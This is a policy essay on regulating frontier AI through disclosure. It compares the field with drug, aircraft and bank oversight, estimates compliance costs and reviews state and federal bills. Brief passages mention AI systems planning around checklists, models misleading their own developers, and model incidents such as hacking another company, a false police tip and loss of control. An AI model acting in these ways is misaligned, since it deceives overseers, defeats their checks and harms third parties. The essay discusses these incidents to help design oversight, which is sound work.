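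Governments know some things that developers don't, such as the results of the NSA's classified tests. The gap between what developers know and what governments know is wider on how companies use AI to build more AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls public disclosure about common practices in AI development minimal.

### Whether disclosure reduced harm elsewhere

The FDA had worrying figures on Vioxx for years, and the Federal Reserve had recorded 31 faults at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. These cases suggest that giving regulators the facts doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The New York Fed's comparison of matched banks is better evidence that oversight works. But bank examiners can order changes as well as read files, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from disclosure.

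A study of American mines offers closer evidence. Since 2010, publicly listed companies have had to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although the mining regulator had already put this information online. In 2017, Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared these mines with others whose owners did not have to file such reports. Violations and injuries fell by roughly a tenth at the listed companies' mines, and productivity also fell slightly.

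Disclosure can therefore reduce harm without giving the regulator new powers. But the improvement came from informing investors, which a confidential report to a state emergency agency would not do. The value of such a report depends on whether officials are able and willing to act on it.

### How AI compares with drugs, aircraft and banks

| | Medicines | Airliners | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
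| Agreed measure of safety | Usually, such as deaths within a year | Yes, the expected rate of catastrophic failures | Partly, such as the ratio of capital to loans | No |
| Pace of change | Years of trials, then a fixed product | Designs last for decades | Finances can change within days | New models every few months, with changes in between |
| Record of past accidents | Millions of reports of side effects | About a century of crash investigations | Thousands of failures since the 1930s | Some incidents, but no catastrophe |
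| Defined use | On the label, though doctors can depart from it | Flight within set limits | Licensed business, but with many new products | Almost any task on a computer |
| Power to halt or recall | Regulators can stop sales | Regulators can ground a fleet | Regulators can close a bank overnight | Developers can switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall a downloaded one |
| National borders | Separate approvals, some shared inspections | Widely shared standards and certificates | National supervisors, shared standards | Instant worldwide release, few shared rules |

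Drugs and aircraft are poor matches for AI on most of these points. Banks are closer, because their supervisors have long had to judge changing businesses without a fully reliable measure of their safety.

The lack of agreed measurements mainly weakens the case for an AI version of FDA approval, because approval needs a pass mark. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup* objects that the framework relies on measurements nobody has agreed on, including for loss of control and for cyber and biological capabilities. Incident reporting can work without agreed measurements, because officials can still learn something from a case in which a model hacked another company.

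AI changes quickly, which is a problem for any report written only once. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might, by making repeated attempts or reasoning for longer, match a capability that would normally take 10²⁶. Ansari finds that the main legal thresholds ignore computation used after training. This is a good reason to require continuing disclosure, as bank supervisors do, but officials also have to keep up with what they receive. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long a new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The figures would be a warning that the developer might be training its next model before anyone had resolved the questions about the last one, though the proposal doesn't claim that checking must be faster than building.

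AI's short accident record makes reports harder to interpret. Crash investigators have learned which small faults tend to precede disasters, but an official with reports of a thousand odd AI incidents would have to guess which ones mattered. Regulators can build that record only by collecting reports, as NASA did in aviation. For the worst risks, such as an engineered pandemic, they can't wait for cases to learn from.

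An AI model that its developer hosts is easier to recall than a medicine. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every user in June, while a drug company can't retrieve the tablets already in people's homes. But once people have downloaded a model, a regulator that learns of a danger can only help others prepare for it. The case for disclosure before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable models.

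A Hoover Institution paper argues that verification makes AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. That is a serious problem for an international treaty but matters less for a national law, because the United States can demand records from American companies wherever their customers live, though not from a developer in China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared state bills, the EU's AI Act and voluntary schemes, and found that even friendly governments differ on definitions and on whom to cover.

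### "Principles, not proof"

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, examines 50 older ways of controlling power or risk, from football referees to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that each analogy fails in some respect when applied to frontier AI. People designed the old mechanisms for slower activities within one country, and for risks that they could describe in advance and mostly undo. Peer review is too slow for AI, for example, bank supervisors' authority ends at the national border, and a product recall doesn't work on a model that people have downloaded. A checklist fails if the system can read it and plan around it.

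The paper treats the old mechanisms as "principles, not proof". Where one does not carry over to AI, the paper takes this as a sign that a new rule has to add something. It also considers the mechanisms' failures, including the 737 MAX and Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had voiced concerns for years before the bank collapsed in 2023.

This is a sensible way to use precedent, but the list of 50 examples is weak evidence that the mechanisms work. The writers chose the examples themselves and did not measure how much harm each one prevented. The paper discloses that three of its four writers also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

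AI systems that plan around a check also have a partial precedent in banking, where bankers designed credit lines to last just under a year to get around the capital rules. But the banks' managers knew what they were doing, whereas an AI developer might pass on a false reassurance because its own model had misled it. A regulator therefore can't rely on the company's honesty alone.

### What disclosure would cost

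If a developer needed 20 people to comply with a disclosure law, at $500,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is about 3% of the budget for a company that spends $300 million a year on AI, and 0.025% for one that spends $40 billion, roughly Anthropic's current annual rate for computing alone. The cost is small for the industry, but as a share of spending it is more than 100 times larger for the smaller company.

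This is why opponents worry that regulation protects large incumbents. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by reserving the expensive duties for large companies, as all three state laws do, but they can't remove it, because a growing company will eventually become large enough for those duties to apply.

### OpenAI's change of mind on SB 53

OpenAI used this argument in 2025 when it lobbied against SB 53, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot". On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to make the law stricter. Constantin notes that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes.

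OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It defined an incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the false police tip or the visa applications from Anthropic's models.

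Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His criticism carries some weight because his company might sell more if the law required more monitoring. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

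Both motives are plausible. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had a commercial reason to want competitors to bear the same costs. But at $2 an hour per H100 chip, a training run that reached SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Few start-ups can afford that, so the "moat" would mostly affect companies that are already large. The criticism would be stronger if California lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, because a run that size would cost about $14 million at the same rate.

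OpenAI's position on state laws is also less clear than its August request suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology says the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June would displace those laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman as $25 million donors to Leading the Future, a political network that wants one federal law to override state laws.

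### Reasons not to look, and not to tell

A reporting duty can discourage developers from searching their records for incidents, and the official inquiries that followed Anthropic's disclosures gave its rivals another reason not to look. Promises of leniency can reduce this reluctance, but lawmakers could also require developers to search. OpenAI's proposal on monitoring would create such a requirement for one kind of incident.

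Officials might also use what they learn for political purposes. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that such pressure would violate the First Amendment, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from the lawsuit. New York has put its AI office in the same department. An official with confidential files on a developer could press the developer to change how its models discuss politics.

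A government can pressure a developer without any disclosure law, as the June export controls on Anthropic showed. A well-drafted law might even reduce the danger of such pressure by requiring officials to give written reasons and giving the company a quick hearing.

### Four views of what to require

In their Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer and colleagues argue that transparency should come first. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets policymakers learn before they commit to stricter rules. Singer and colleagues expect stronger measures to follow, including ways to ensure that officials hear enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports the case for better incident reporting, since SB 53 arguably did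 not cover it.

Critics argue that this approach still leaves companies in charge of their own tests. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describes developers as "grading their own homework" under the state laws. It calls for independent tests of the models themselves, with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that legal duties should attach to companies instead of models. A law might cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would apply to the company's security, its internal use of AI and its treatment of staff who raise concerns, none of which is specific to a single model. It would also keep working if training became cheaper, whereas the compute threshold in the state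 laws already misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But a company can spend a lot on harmless products, and a small company could copy a dangerous capability cheaply. A spending threshold therefore works best alongside some test of what a company's models can do.

Supporters of full supervision think officials need to examine companies for themselves. Wills has made the general case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a detailed version in which developers would:

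- publish safety frameworks that meet federal standards;
- undergo examination by the government;
- file confidential reports every quarter, and after any material change, on how far they have automated AI research.

The government would publish a combined summary once a year. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that approved private assessors could gradually take over much of the checking, provided the government kept the power to act when those assessors failed. This plan would give officials the best chance of noticing what a company had missed. It also depends most heavily on hiring people who could earn much more at the companies they examine.

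Opponents of new duties argue that rules could delay the benefits of AI. If AI speeds up medical research, for example, people may die because of the delay, as Peltzman argued about drug regulation. They also fear falling behind China. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and hold back American leadership in AI.

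These concerns are stronger objections to requiring approval before release than to requiring disclosure. A company can usually file a report without stopping work, and the three state laws are so similar that one set of records could meet most of their requirements. But opponents can point to drug regulation, where a 1938 duty to submit safety evidence became a requirement for approval in 1962. A developer that expects the same to happen with AI has a reason to resist even a modest reporting law.

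### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft relied on published safety frameworks and testing reports and did not require government approval before a model's release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also have overridden state laws for three years.

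On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced its core provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The table lists both alongside the three later proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared.

| Proposal | What developers would disclose | Could the government block a model? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Safety frameworks, testing and incidents | No approval required before release | Overrides rules on AI development for three years |
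| FRONTIER Act, July version | Model risks and incidents; larger companies add frameworks, audits and risks from internal use | Temporarily, if a catastrophe is imminent | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Information for a federal testing regime and independent verifiers | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Evidence needed for approval before release, with independent verifiers | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
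| SAFE AI Act, draft | Access for government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The July version of FRONTIER shows how much depends on drafting. Its definition of a critical safety incident improves on those in the state laws, because it would cover theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, interprets the definition as covering any model that escapes from a test. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. But the post also points out that the bill requires little detail in the reports, gives officials no power to demand more and leaves out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers.

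The largest developers would have to give a licensed private verifier access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend the model, including its internal use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would give some protection against political misuse.

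The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and tells the new regulator to take account of more efficient training methods. A less obvious weakness of the bill is that the regulator could only raise the threshold and would need Congress to lower it.

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws, could also leave a gap in regulation. The July version gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that under OpenAI's proposal, state laws could be overridden before the federal system was working. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow pre-emption only under a strong federal law, and only for the specific functions that law covers.

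None of these proposals is likely to pass in its present form before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills expire then, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The House sent the July version of FRONTIER to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The new Congress will be more favourable to regulation because Democrats won both houses in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicted that Congress would pass a stronger law than the July version within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, approval of the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption. The day after the election, he expected Democrats to hold perhaps 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

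President Trump could still veto a bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If Democrats ended up with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the highest House figure Hashim gave, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because the defeat could make him rethink his advisers' approach and because AI companies are softening their opposition. This is one commentator's forecast, made within hours of the results. Trump's main steps since then have been to seek voluntary commitments from the companies and encourage them to share information.
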